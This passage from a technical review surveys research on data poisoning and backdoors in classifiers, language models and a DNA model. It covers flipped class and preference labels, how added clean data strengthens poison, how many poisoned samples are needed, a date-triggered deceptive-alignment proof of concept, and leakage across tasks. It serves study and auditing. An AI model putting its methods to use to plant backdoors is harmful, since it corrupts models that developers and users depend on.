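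Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced the attack in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a study of how to audit labels for such flips. With 3% of labels flipped, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of truck images with the trigger and lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points. On three other pairs of classes, it succeeded between 94% and 99% of the time.

The attack is weaker under other conditions. With 1,000 flips, Jha and colleagues reached 21% with a trigger that alters three pixels, and 48% with the wave pattern on a different type of network. In their experiment closest to fine-tuning, they trained only the last layer of a large pretrained vision model, and 1,500 flips designed for a small network gave 40%.

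All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, as does the evidence for *Clean-image Backdoor*, an earlier label-only attack on models that assign several labels to one image. None of these studies tested a language model or a LoRA adapter. Success on images may not carry over to text, because ordinary photographs can contain faint traces of a wave pattern, whereas a rare phrase is either in a sentence or not. But a language model represents an unseen phrase through features it shares with other text, so a label-only attack on text may still be possible.

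### How clean data can strengthen the poison

The two-feature example included 500 clean unfavourable reviews, nearly all labelled "negative". Without them, the classifier could have fitted the poisoned labels by labelling every unfavourable review positive, and it would not have needed the trigger. Clarke and colleagues studied cases in which poison has little effect by itself and produces a backdoor only when clean examples are added for contrast. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

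Their simplest case uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a small network that could already read digits and in which all weights can change. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. They also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, half of which had a patch in the bottom left corner so that the network couldn't treat every patch as a sign of 7.

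With the patch in place, the network read 9.8% of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, even though these digits had never been poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while the rate without the patch stayed at 0.3% or less. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead gave 6.2%, so the contrast mattered, not just the amount of data.

Adding the clean images cut the poisoning rate from 20% of the training set to 4.3%. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the network also trained on each poisoned image only about 8 times, down from about 38. Even so, the backdoor became six times as effective on the unpoisoned digits.

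Training on the poisoned data alone, however, made the network read 83.5% of *unpatched* images of 0 to 4 as 7, which anyone testing it would have noticed at once. Adding clean images removed that error and left the patch as the signal for 7.

### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a linear regression. Let $\theta$ be how strongly the poisoned examples show some trait, such as the label 7. A poisoned example contains both the training task and the trigger, and the model splits the trait between them as $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$. A clean example contains the task without the trigger or the trait. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and leaving out random noise, training minimises

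$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the clean examples involve exactly the same task as the poisoned ones and 0 if the two tasks are unrelated. The last two terms keep the model close to its original state, and $c$ is now a constant, not the wording of a review. The constant $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because the task runs through the whole example, while the trigger is only a name or a patch. A small change to the weights can therefore attach the trait to the task, but attaching it to the trigger takes a larger change.

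Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}) = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

and solving for the trigger's share of the trait gives

$$L = \frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

More poison shrinks only the second term in the denominator. Without clean data, the third term is $c/a$, which is large, so $L$ stays near zero no matter how much poison there is. Clean examples of the same task shrink the third term. The table uses the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, with $q = 1$.

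| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poisoning rate | Trigger's share, $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 3% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 100% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 2% |

Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisoned examples alone determines the trigger's share. Two of these datasets have a poisoning rate of 50%, but the trigger's share is 63% in one and 2% in the other. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the share can be 3% or 76%.

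$L$ describes inputs that contain the trigger but not the training task. On inputs like the poisoned ones, $b_{\text{task}}$ also contributes to the trait. In the first row, $b_{\text{task}}$ accounts for 96% of the trait, so the model would show the trait with or without the trigger, much as the MNIST network read most images of 0 to 4 as 7. In the fourth row, it accounts for 1%, and the trait appears only with the trigger. The same reasoning fits Lelle's adapters, whose training data always included the original injections as a contrast.

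### The effect in language models

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B. The poisoned responses were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was told to answer only in German, and each prompt included the user name Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from such data when it has the same starting weights as the model that wrote it. After training on 5,000 of these lists, the model never answered Michael in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for other names. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone made no difference.

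The experiment with examples of cheating is more worrying because the trait is harmful. Diluting the poisoned examples with clean ones raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%. The clean examples were the original model's honest answers to similar small tasks, such as writing a poem or a short program. The training set always had 970 examples, so the diluted version held only 194 poisoned ones, a fifth as many as the undiluted version. Under an ordinary system prompt, the model trained on the diluted version gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time.

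Each rate is the average of the highest values reached during training in three runs, which somewhat overstates the results for every setting. The poison consisted of whole responses, so no labels were flipped in the strict sense.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of clean data. Replacing the honest answers with general instructions lowered it from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%, about the same as with poison alone. The regression predicts this decline as $q$ falls.

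Other results don't fit the regression. Without any clean data, about 50,000 poisoned number lists were enough to teach Gemma-3-4b, another small open-weight model, to answer in German, although the regression predicted that $L$ would stay near zero. Too much clean data can also weaken the poison. With only 50 poisoned MNIST digits, the effect declined once a training batch contained less than half a poisoned digit on average. When the poison came from a dataset of risky financial advice, it made the model misaligned even without clean data, so there was no homeopathic learning. Adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

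### Does the count matter more than the fraction?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the amount of clean data hardly matters, which seems to contradict Clarke and colleagues. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. Adding 250 of these documents gave every model a backdoor, but adding 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

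The two-feature classifier suggests a reason. Clean examples don't affect the trigger's weight, so the poisoned examples move it equally far in one pass through the data whether there are a thousand clean examples or a million. Anthropic, which took part in the study, also objects to percentages on practical grounds, because a fixed share of a growing pretraining set soon amounts to more poisoned data than anyone could realistically plant.

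Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They also found it in supervised fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They didn't test preference labels or reinforcement learning, and none of their attacks consisted of flipped class labels.

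Their results and Clarke and colleagues' can both be right, because Souly and colleagues' models always had something to compare the poison with. In the fine-tuning runs, every poisoned request had a clean counterpart, a harmful request without the trigger that the model refused. What they varied was the amount of harmless, unrelated data. If $q$ is zero for that data and the number of contrasting examples equals $n_p$, the formula becomes

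$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_p)}$$

which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. In pretraining, ordinary text provides plenty of contrast from the start, so the last term is negligible and adding more text changes little. This reconciliation is an inference from the regression, and neither group tested it.

In *SilentCall* (2026), the number of poisoned examples determined whether fine-tuning created a backdoor, while their share of the data showed no steady relationship with success. Its 161 runs tried to give Qwen3-4B a backdoor that made hidden calls to outside tools, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. The benign data affected how often the backdoor appeared without the trigger. In runs with at least as many benign as poisoned examples, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor used it on no more than 2% of untriggered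 prompts.

But the number of poisoned documents needed depends on the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in its pretraining data, 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. After the later stages of training, the trigger worked on about 1% of prompts. At ten times that poisoning rate, it worked on 20%. Producing gibberish is probably much easier for a model to learn, and to retain through later training, than agentic behaviour.

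In Lelle's experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the model. Qwen 2.5 1.5B needed 23 for attack success above 90%, while the 7B version reached 96% with 15. Lelle always added the poisoned examples to the same 546 clean prompts, so their count and their fraction of the dataset rose together, and these experiments can't show which mattered.

An auditor who finds 25 suspicious examples in a dataset therefore can't dismiss them just because they are a tiny share of it. Training a model on those 25 alone wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because they may produce one only when combined with the rest of the dataset.

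## How does poisoned fine-tuning steer generated output?

For a model that writes free text, the closest counterpart of flipping a class label is flipping a preference label, so that the worse of two responses counts as the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train on preference labels, adjusts the language model's own probabilities to favour the preferred responses, so it needs no separate reward model.

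### What a flipped preference does to training

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The value $z$ measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the copy.

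Let $D = \nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)$, the direction in which the weights should move to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,D$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a correctly labelled pair pushes them along $D$. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both $z$ and $D$, which makes the gradient $+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,D$, so the flipped pair pushes the weights along $-D$. The same formulas hold under LoRA, except that the gradients cover only the adapter's weights.

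Suppose the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred response refuses and the rejected one complies. Suppose also that training has so far raised the log-probability of the refusal by 12 and lowered that of the compliant answer by 8. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z = 0.1 \times (12 + 8) = 2$.

| | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 2 | −2 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Size of the push, as a multiple of $D$ | 0.012 | 0.088 |
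| Response that becomes more likely | Refusal | Compliant answer |

The flipped pair's gradient is 7.4 times as large as the correctly labeled pair's, because the model already favors the correct label. At the start of training, when $z = 0$, the two gradients would be equally large.

If an attacker flips a share $e$ of many similar pairs at random, the opposing pushes balance when $(1-e)\,\sigma(-z) = e\,\sigma(z)$, or

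$$z = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The log-odds that a preference pair is labelled correctly are 2.9 when 5% of pairs are flipped, 1.1 at 25% and 0 at 50%. Random flips therefore weaken the model's preference for better responses but don't reverse it until more than half the pairs are wrong, as with two-class labels. Flips tied to a trigger can reverse it with a much smaller share of flipped pairs, because no correctly labelled pair contains the trigger.

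The two pushes in the table add up to $\beta$ for any $z$, so flipping a pair always changes its gradient by $\beta D$. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, apply this to log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features, so $D$ is constant too. They prove that an attacker who wants training to end at a particular model must flip at least $\lVert g \rVert / 2\beta$ labels, where $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at that model. Since $g$ is mostly a sum over the clean pairs, doubling the dataset roughly doubles this minimum. We therefore shouldn't expect the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors to hold here, where there is no trigger.

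A flip also matters more when the two responses are very different, because $D$ is then larger. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs, 30% of them with flipped labels. When the flipped pairs were those with the greatest potential impact, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the resulting policy and a cleanly trained one was 0.155. Leaving out those 48,000 pairs reduced it to 0.018, so wrong labels did much more harm than missing ones. These policies ranked existing responses by their sentence embeddings and didn't generate text.

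### Flipped preferences in chat models

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this attack on full-sized language models. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by DPO with rank-8 adapters, on 42,537 pairs that teach a model to avoid harmful answers. To create the backdoor, they added a trigger to the end of the prompt in some pairs and flipped those pairs' preference labels.

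They chose the pairs either at random or by score. To choose by score, they trained a model on clean data and picked the pairs with the highest $z$. By the gradient formula, flipping these pairs would push that model hardest. These pairs probably also include the clearest contrasts between safe and harmful responses, whereas many random pairs may contain no seriously harmful response to promote.

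The table shows results for Llama 2 after five epochs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers from 1 to 5. The reward gap is how much lower a reward model trained on clean data scored the answers with the trigger than without it.

| Share of all pairs poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, selected pairs | Reward gap, random pairs | Reward gap, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
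| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough to poison the model if the attacker selects them. Those pairs did as much harm as 4% chosen at random according to GPT-4's ratings, but somewhat less according to the reward model's scores. The result also depends on training length, since the GPT-4 rating at 0.5% was only 2.09 after two epochs. For Mistral, the reward gap after five epochs was 1.62 at 0.5% and 4.57 at 1%, so 0.5% isn't a general threshold.

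Selecting the best pairs requires a copy of the victim's model trained on the clean data, and the best pairs differ between models. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. On Mistral, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by score, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. This fits the balance calculation, in which random flips cancel the preference only at 50%. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider even 25% impractical for a real attacker.

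A lower $\beta$ made the backdoor stronger. For a given $z$, the change in log-probabilities is $z/\beta$, so with half the $\beta$, the model moves twice as far from its starting point before reaching the same loss.

Pathmanathan and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a model against a separate reward model, is less certain. Their PPO results come from an earlier study by Rando and Tramèr, in which a backdoor required poisoning 3–4% of the data and selecting pairs by their reward difference didn't help. DPO needed about the same amount when pairs were chosen at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes selection less effective, but the studies may also have differed in other ways that matter.

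### Which qualities can flipped preferences damage?

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 open-weight models, again using DPO, with rank-16 adapters. One of their attacks flipped preference labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. In 5% of the pairs, they added a short everyday question to the prompt as a trigger and labeled the response that was worse on one chosen quality as preferred. They scored the results with a reward model and compared each poisoned model with one trained the same way on clean data.

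With the trigger, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points out of 100, depending on the model, and instruction-following by 15 to 48. Truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 points and honesty by no more than 12. Without the trigger, each score stayed within about 3 points of the clean model's.

Honesty held up better than helpfulness, even though the poisoned pairs differed more in honesty. By the dataset's ratings, the newly preferred responses in the honesty attack were on average 2.3 points less honest than the ones they replaced, while those in the helpfulness attack were 1.9 points less helpful. Length may be part of the explanation, because a model can learn to write less on any prompt, while a false statement usually applies to only one question. In the helpfulness attack, the newly preferred responses averaged 163 words and the rejected ones 230, whereas in the honesty and truthfulness attacks the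 newly preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones.

The training algorithm made some difference. When Fu and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B's helpfulness and harmlessness on another preference dataset, the two scores fell by an average of 30.0 points under DPO and 28.6 under rDPO, a variant designed for noisy preference labels. Flips tied to a trigger follow a consistent rule, so a method that allows for random mistakes may not help much against them.

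Another variant, IPO, lost only 22.7 points, but without the trigger its helpfulness differed from the clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO. Both differences are far larger than the 3 points on UltraFeedback, so a trigger doesn't always confine the effect of flipped preferences.

### Replacing responses instead of flipping labels

In PoisonBench's other attack, a language model rewrote the preferred responses to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and the preference labels stayed the same. The poisoned pairs made up 3% of the dataset. Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger then raised the share of answers that mentioned the planted subject by 0.7 percentage points (Yi-1.5-9B) to 82 points (Qwen-1.5-14B).

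Where the attack worked well, it also made the triggered answers worse in other respects. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers from clean Qwen-1.5-14B more helpful than the dataset's original preferred responses 58% of the time. For the version trained to mention Trump, the rate fell to 26%.

Fu and colleagues say that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, based on formulas they fitted to the results at different poisoning rates. One of the formulas gives the frequency $f$ with which Llama-3-8B mentions Tesla when the poisoning rate is $r$:

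$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

The formula predicts almost no effect at very low poisoning rates. The predicted frequency rises from 0.06% with no poison to 0.07% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, then reaches 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The formula can't hold at much higher rates, because the predicted frequency would soon exceed 100%. The corresponding formula for Trump already exceeds it at a poisoning rate of 3%. A curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off would make more sense.

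The trigger for a poisoned response can also be a subject instead of an added phrase. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen and Gemma models on data that paired harmless requests about preventing self-harm or drug overdoses with refusals. Ordinary users could set off this backdoor by asking for help. In a separate task, the researchers mislabelled tweets about AI as "negative". This was strict label flipping, because the subject was already in the tweets.

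Wu and colleagues poisoned between 2% and 10% of the data and reached attack success rates of 82% to 100% on new inputs across these two tasks and a multiple-choice test. Training on the poisoned data also raised the models' benchmark scores in all 30 configurations, so a developer who judged the data by those scores would have had a reason to use it.

### A backdoor in a DNA model's adapter

Koilakos and colleagues created their DNA backdoor by changing the training sequences, not by flipping labels. They trained rank-16 adapters for Evo 2 7B with 27.1 million trainable parameters, equal to 0.41% of the base model's parameter count.

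The trigger was a sequence of 19 letters, the typical form of the site where the protein CTCF binds to DNA. In each poisoned stretch of DNA, the 1,000 letters after the trigger were all A (adenine). The adapters were trained for one pass through the 50,000 stretches, and only the 17,196 that overlapped CTCF sites could be poisoned.

After training, Koilakos and colleagues gave each model 50 prompts that ended in the exact trigger, 50 that ended in a natural near-match and 50 with no trigger. They counted an output as an activation only if all 520 letters were A.

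| Share of CTCF stretches poisoned | Share of the whole training set | Activation, exact trigger | Activation, near-match | Activation, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03% | 0% | about 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.72% | 11.8% | about 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.44% | 76.0% | about 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 5.16% | 88.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 20% | 6.88% | 91.4% | 5.2% | 0% |
| 40% | 13.76% | 95.6% | 18.8% | 0% |
| 60% | 20.64% | 97.2% | 21.4% | 0% |
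| 100% | 34.39% | 99.6% | 32.0% | 0% |

Most of the rise happens between 5% and 10%. The 3% run contained 516 poisoned stretches and never produced the payload, whereas Lelle's classifier adapters needed only about 25 poisoned examples. One likely reason is that the DNA model had to generate 520 correct letters in a row, while the classifier had to change only one label. The DNA model also trained on each poisoned stretch only once, while Lelle's adapters made about five passes through their data.

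The zeros in the last column are uncertain because they rest on 500 outputs from only 50 prompts. They also don't completely isolate the trigger's effect, because the prompts with the trigger came from CTCF sites and those without it came from outside them. The near-match prompts partly make up for this, since they also came from CTCF sites and hardly any activated the backdoor at 10%. Being near such a site therefore wasn't enough to activate it.

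### Near-matches to the trigger

The near-matches differed from the trigger in up to five of its 19 letters. They occur naturally in human DNA, so a user could activate the backdoor without any attacker inserting the trigger.

Near-matches rarely caused activation until well after the exact trigger worked reliably. At 20% poisoning, four fifths of the CTCF stretches were clean, and many of them would have given the model examples of a similar sequence followed by ordinary DNA. At 100%, none of the CTCF stretches provided such examples. The averages may also hide large differences between prompts. A rate of 5.2% is 26 of 500 outputs, which could come from as few as three of the 50 prompts.

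The model may have already seen near-matches to the trigger in training. To poison a stretch, Koilakos and colleagues looked for the best partial match to the trigger, with up to five mismatches, and inserted an exact copy if there wasn't one. They then wrote the payload after that position. If they left the partial matches unchanged, some of the training data directly taught the model to produce the payload after a near-match, so the activation on similar prompts wasn't leakage.

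Their pretraining experiments, which trained all the weights of two smaller DNA models from scratch, don't have this problem, because every poisoned sequence contained the exact trigger. Changing one random letter of the CTCF trigger left activation at 40% in a small version of Evo 2 and 54% in GENERator. Changing two letters left it at 8% and 27%.

One backdoor planted in GENERator during pretraining failed. The model processes DNA in blocks of six letters, and the backdoor's trigger ended in a block that appeared about 31 million times in the training data. The roughly 27,000 poisoned examples weren't enough to override what the model had learned about that block from the rest of the data.

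Language models can also respond to triggers that were absent from the training data. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 in poisoned prompts and as 2022 or 2023 in clean ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For years that had not appeared in training, it was 63 for 2020 and 2021, 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. The model had learned a boundary between earlier and later years. Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to behave differently once in use. But the poisoned data taught the model to change its behaviour at that boundary, so the experiment shows only that a date can serve as a trigger.

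In each case, the backdoor spread to inputs that closely resemble the trigger. This fits the kernel view, because two DNA sequences that differ in one letter probably have similar gradients.

The DNA experiments provide little evidence about leakage to unrelated tasks, because every prompt asked the model to continue a natural sequence. The outputs without a trigger kept their normal mix of letters and roughly normal perplexity, so the adapter hadn't noticeably damaged that ability. Koilakos and colleagues didn't test whether it affected anything else, such as Evo 2's ability to predict which gene variants are harmful.

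### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used rank-16 QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned. Depending on the dataset, the poison consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, or insecure code in response to prompts that gave the year as 2025.

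Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.15 to the score for harmful answers after five epochs and 0.09 to the score for political bias (assuming the regression used natural logarithms). For insecure code, the increase was about 0.06, which could easily be due to chance.

The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend on the first two datasets. Its smallest model was unusually vulnerable, so the opposite trend doesn't necessarily mean that its larger models were unusually robust. When Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma-2, the overall trend was statistically significant for every dataset at nearly every epoch. But excluding a family because it contradicts a trend will make the trend look stronger.

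Some of the increase in harmful answers may reflect larger models' greater ability. The scoring system gives more points to specific and convincing answers, so a larger model could score higher than a smaller one even if both complied equally often. Bowen and colleagues suggest two other explanations: larger models learn more from each example, and their safety training may be easier to remove.

They didn't test label flipping, which they consider mainly a problem for classifiers, but PoisonBench provides some evidence on it. Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed, based on their attack with rewritten responses. But in their attack with flipped preferences, larger models lost more on average across the four qualities in all six families with results for more than one size. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the average loss rose at every step, from 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters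 to 33 points at 32 billion. In Gemma-2, it rose from 20 points at 2 billion to 25 at 9 billion. These results are only suggestive, because the larger models may have lost more simply because they started with higher scores.

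## Does a backdoor aimed at one task show up in others?

Poisoning one task can affect others in two ways. Leakage means the payload appears in other tasks without the trigger. Trigger transfer means the trigger also works in tasks the attacker didn't poison. Suppose an attacker poisons a model's summarization data so that its summaries praise any text mentioning James Bond. If the model also adds praise when translating texts that don't mention Bond, the payload has leaked. If it adds praise only to translations that mention him, the trigger has transferred.

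### When the task is the trigger

Sun and colleagues built *PoisonForge* partly to measure leakage to other tasks. Their attack replaces whole responses rather than flipping class labels. It has no trigger phrase for an auditor to find in the data. Any request for the targeted task, such as writing a poem from a title, can produce the payload.

The benchmark varies the poison along four dimensions:

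- the type of payload (a year, a bird, a Central American country or a male pop singer)
- whether the payload is one fixed term or any member of the category
- whether each poisoned response mentions it once or five times
- the length of the response (about 100, 500 or 1,000 words)

Sun and colleagues trained 12 open-weight models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, using rank-64 LoRA for the main results. They mixed ten poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from 20 other tasks. With medium-length poems, the payload appeared in 38.8% of responses on average, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. Mentioning a fixed term five times instead of once raised average success from 26.0% to 57.7%.

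These success rates need to be compared with those of an unpoisoned model, because one of the fixed payloads was the word "birds", which is common in ordinary poems. But with five mentions per poisoned example, the attack also put "Michael Jackson" into 50.4% of poems, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

To measure leakage, Sun and colleagues collected 500 answers to 50 tasks that were absent from the training data. The payload appeared in an average of 0.47% of those answers. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.16% to 1.38%, and the worst configuration reached 6.6%. The paper summarizes leakage as below 0.5%, which is true of the overall average but not of every model. Stronger attacks didn't necessarily leak more. Qwen-3-8B had the highest success rate in any configuration (91.5%) and the lowest average leakage, while Mistral-7B had the lowest average success and nearly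 the highest leakage.

The control was each model before fine-tuning, and the payload never appeared in its outputs on the other tasks. If fine-tuning on clean data alone also makes years or birds appear more often, the poison caused even less leakage than was measured.

A bigger uncertainty is whether leakage depends on how similar a task is to the poisoned one, because Sun and colleagues don't break the results down by task. If the payload appeared in a quarter of the answers to one closely related task and nowhere else, the average across 50 tasks with ten answers each would be only 0.5%.

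Some of the other tasks may also have given the model little opportunity to produce the payload. The collection they came from includes classification and question answering, where mentioning Guatemala would rarely make sense. In the tasks that Sun and colleagues attacked directly, the success rate fell as the request gave the model less freedom, from 38.8% for poems to 22.0% for expanding a short summary into a story and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. Other kinds of creative writing would therefore be a harder test of whether the payload stays in poems.

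The models generalised within the poisoned task. When the payload could be any year from 1970 to 2025, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average. They had learned to mention years in general, but did so almost only in poems.

### Was LoRA responsible?

Sun and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on three of the models, and average attack success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in a small set of directions, whereas full fine-tuning dilutes it. Their results conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning.

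A simpler explanation is that the model learned less overall under full fine-tuning. The learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's, and the model saw each of the ten poisoned examples only six times. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by an average of 0.4 points under full fine-tuning and 0.8 points under LoRA. Sun and colleagues describe the two methods' scores as comparable, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that had barely changed would also keep its scores. Training both methods until they performed equally well on the clean tasks would be a fairer comparison.

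### Poison spread over many tasks

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a similar attack with a better control. They trained Gemma2-9B with rank-64 LoRA on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The poisoned responses advertised a made-up company called Gibble, which a model fine-tuned on clean data never mentioned. They also ran the attack with full fine-tuning to check that the result wasn't a side effect of using adapters.

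One version of the attack used 25 poisoned examples, all from a single task, summarising product reviews, and the other used 50 from a variety of tasks. Chaudhari and colleagues then used each poisoned model as the "teacher" in a process called distillation, training a smaller "student" model, Gemma2-2B, on the teacher's answers.

| Where the poison was | Model | Answers with an advert, attacked tasks | Answers with an advert, other tasks |
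|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Teacher | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| One task | Student | 76.9% | 0.0% |
| Many tasks | Teacher | 69.2% | 5.6% |
| Many tasks | Student | 73.6% | 33.4% |

When Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned only one task, the adverts appeared only in that task, even when tripling the number of poisoned examples pushed the success rate there above 80%. When they poisoned many tasks, adverts also appeared in new tasks, where they were six times as common in the student model's answers as in the teacher's.

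The clean data may explain the difference between teacher and student. The teacher learned from clean examples of 20 other tasks, which showed it where adverts didn't belong. The student learned from the teacher's answers in ten tasks. In the many-task attack, about 69% of those answers would have contained an advert, and none of the tasks was clean. In the one-task attack, nine of the ten tasks were clean, and the student kept the adverts to the tenth. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but one could add a few clean tasks to the student's data and see whether the 33.4% falls.

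### Triggers in tasks that were never poisoned

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a trigger planted in some tasks also works in others, using versions of T5, an older language model from Google. In their first experiment, they trained on ten classification datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic comments, with roughly 500 examples each. They added poisoned examples to five of the datasets. Each was a negative or toxic text that mentioned "James Bond" but was labeled positive or "not toxic". The attack altered the inputs as well as flipping the labels, because a program had replaced other names in the texts with the trigger.

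They then tested the model on negative texts mentioning James Bond from 13 datasets not used in training. With 100 poisoned examples, or about 2% of the training set, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these texts. When the 100 poisoned examples had correct labels, it misclassified 55.6%. The trigger could therefore transfer without mislabelling, but mislabelling made it much stronger.

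Some of the new datasets closely resembled the poisoned ones. For example, one poisoned dataset and one test dataset both involved judging whether a comment was insulting. Transfer also varied by task. In one comparison, where Wan and colleagues chose the poisoned texts at random, the trigger worked on 83.8% of the new sentiment texts but only 37.7% of the new toxicity texts.

Their second experiment, a harder test, used 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks from categories absent from training, such as title generation. Here they replaced whole responses, so that the poisoned answer only repeated the trigger phrase. They kept the total number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied the number of tasks containing them.

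Inserting the trigger lowered scores on the test tasks by 43 to 46 points when the poison was spread over 36 tasks. When the same amount of poison was in only two tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop in a clean model. With 18 poisoned tasks, the drop varied from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs.

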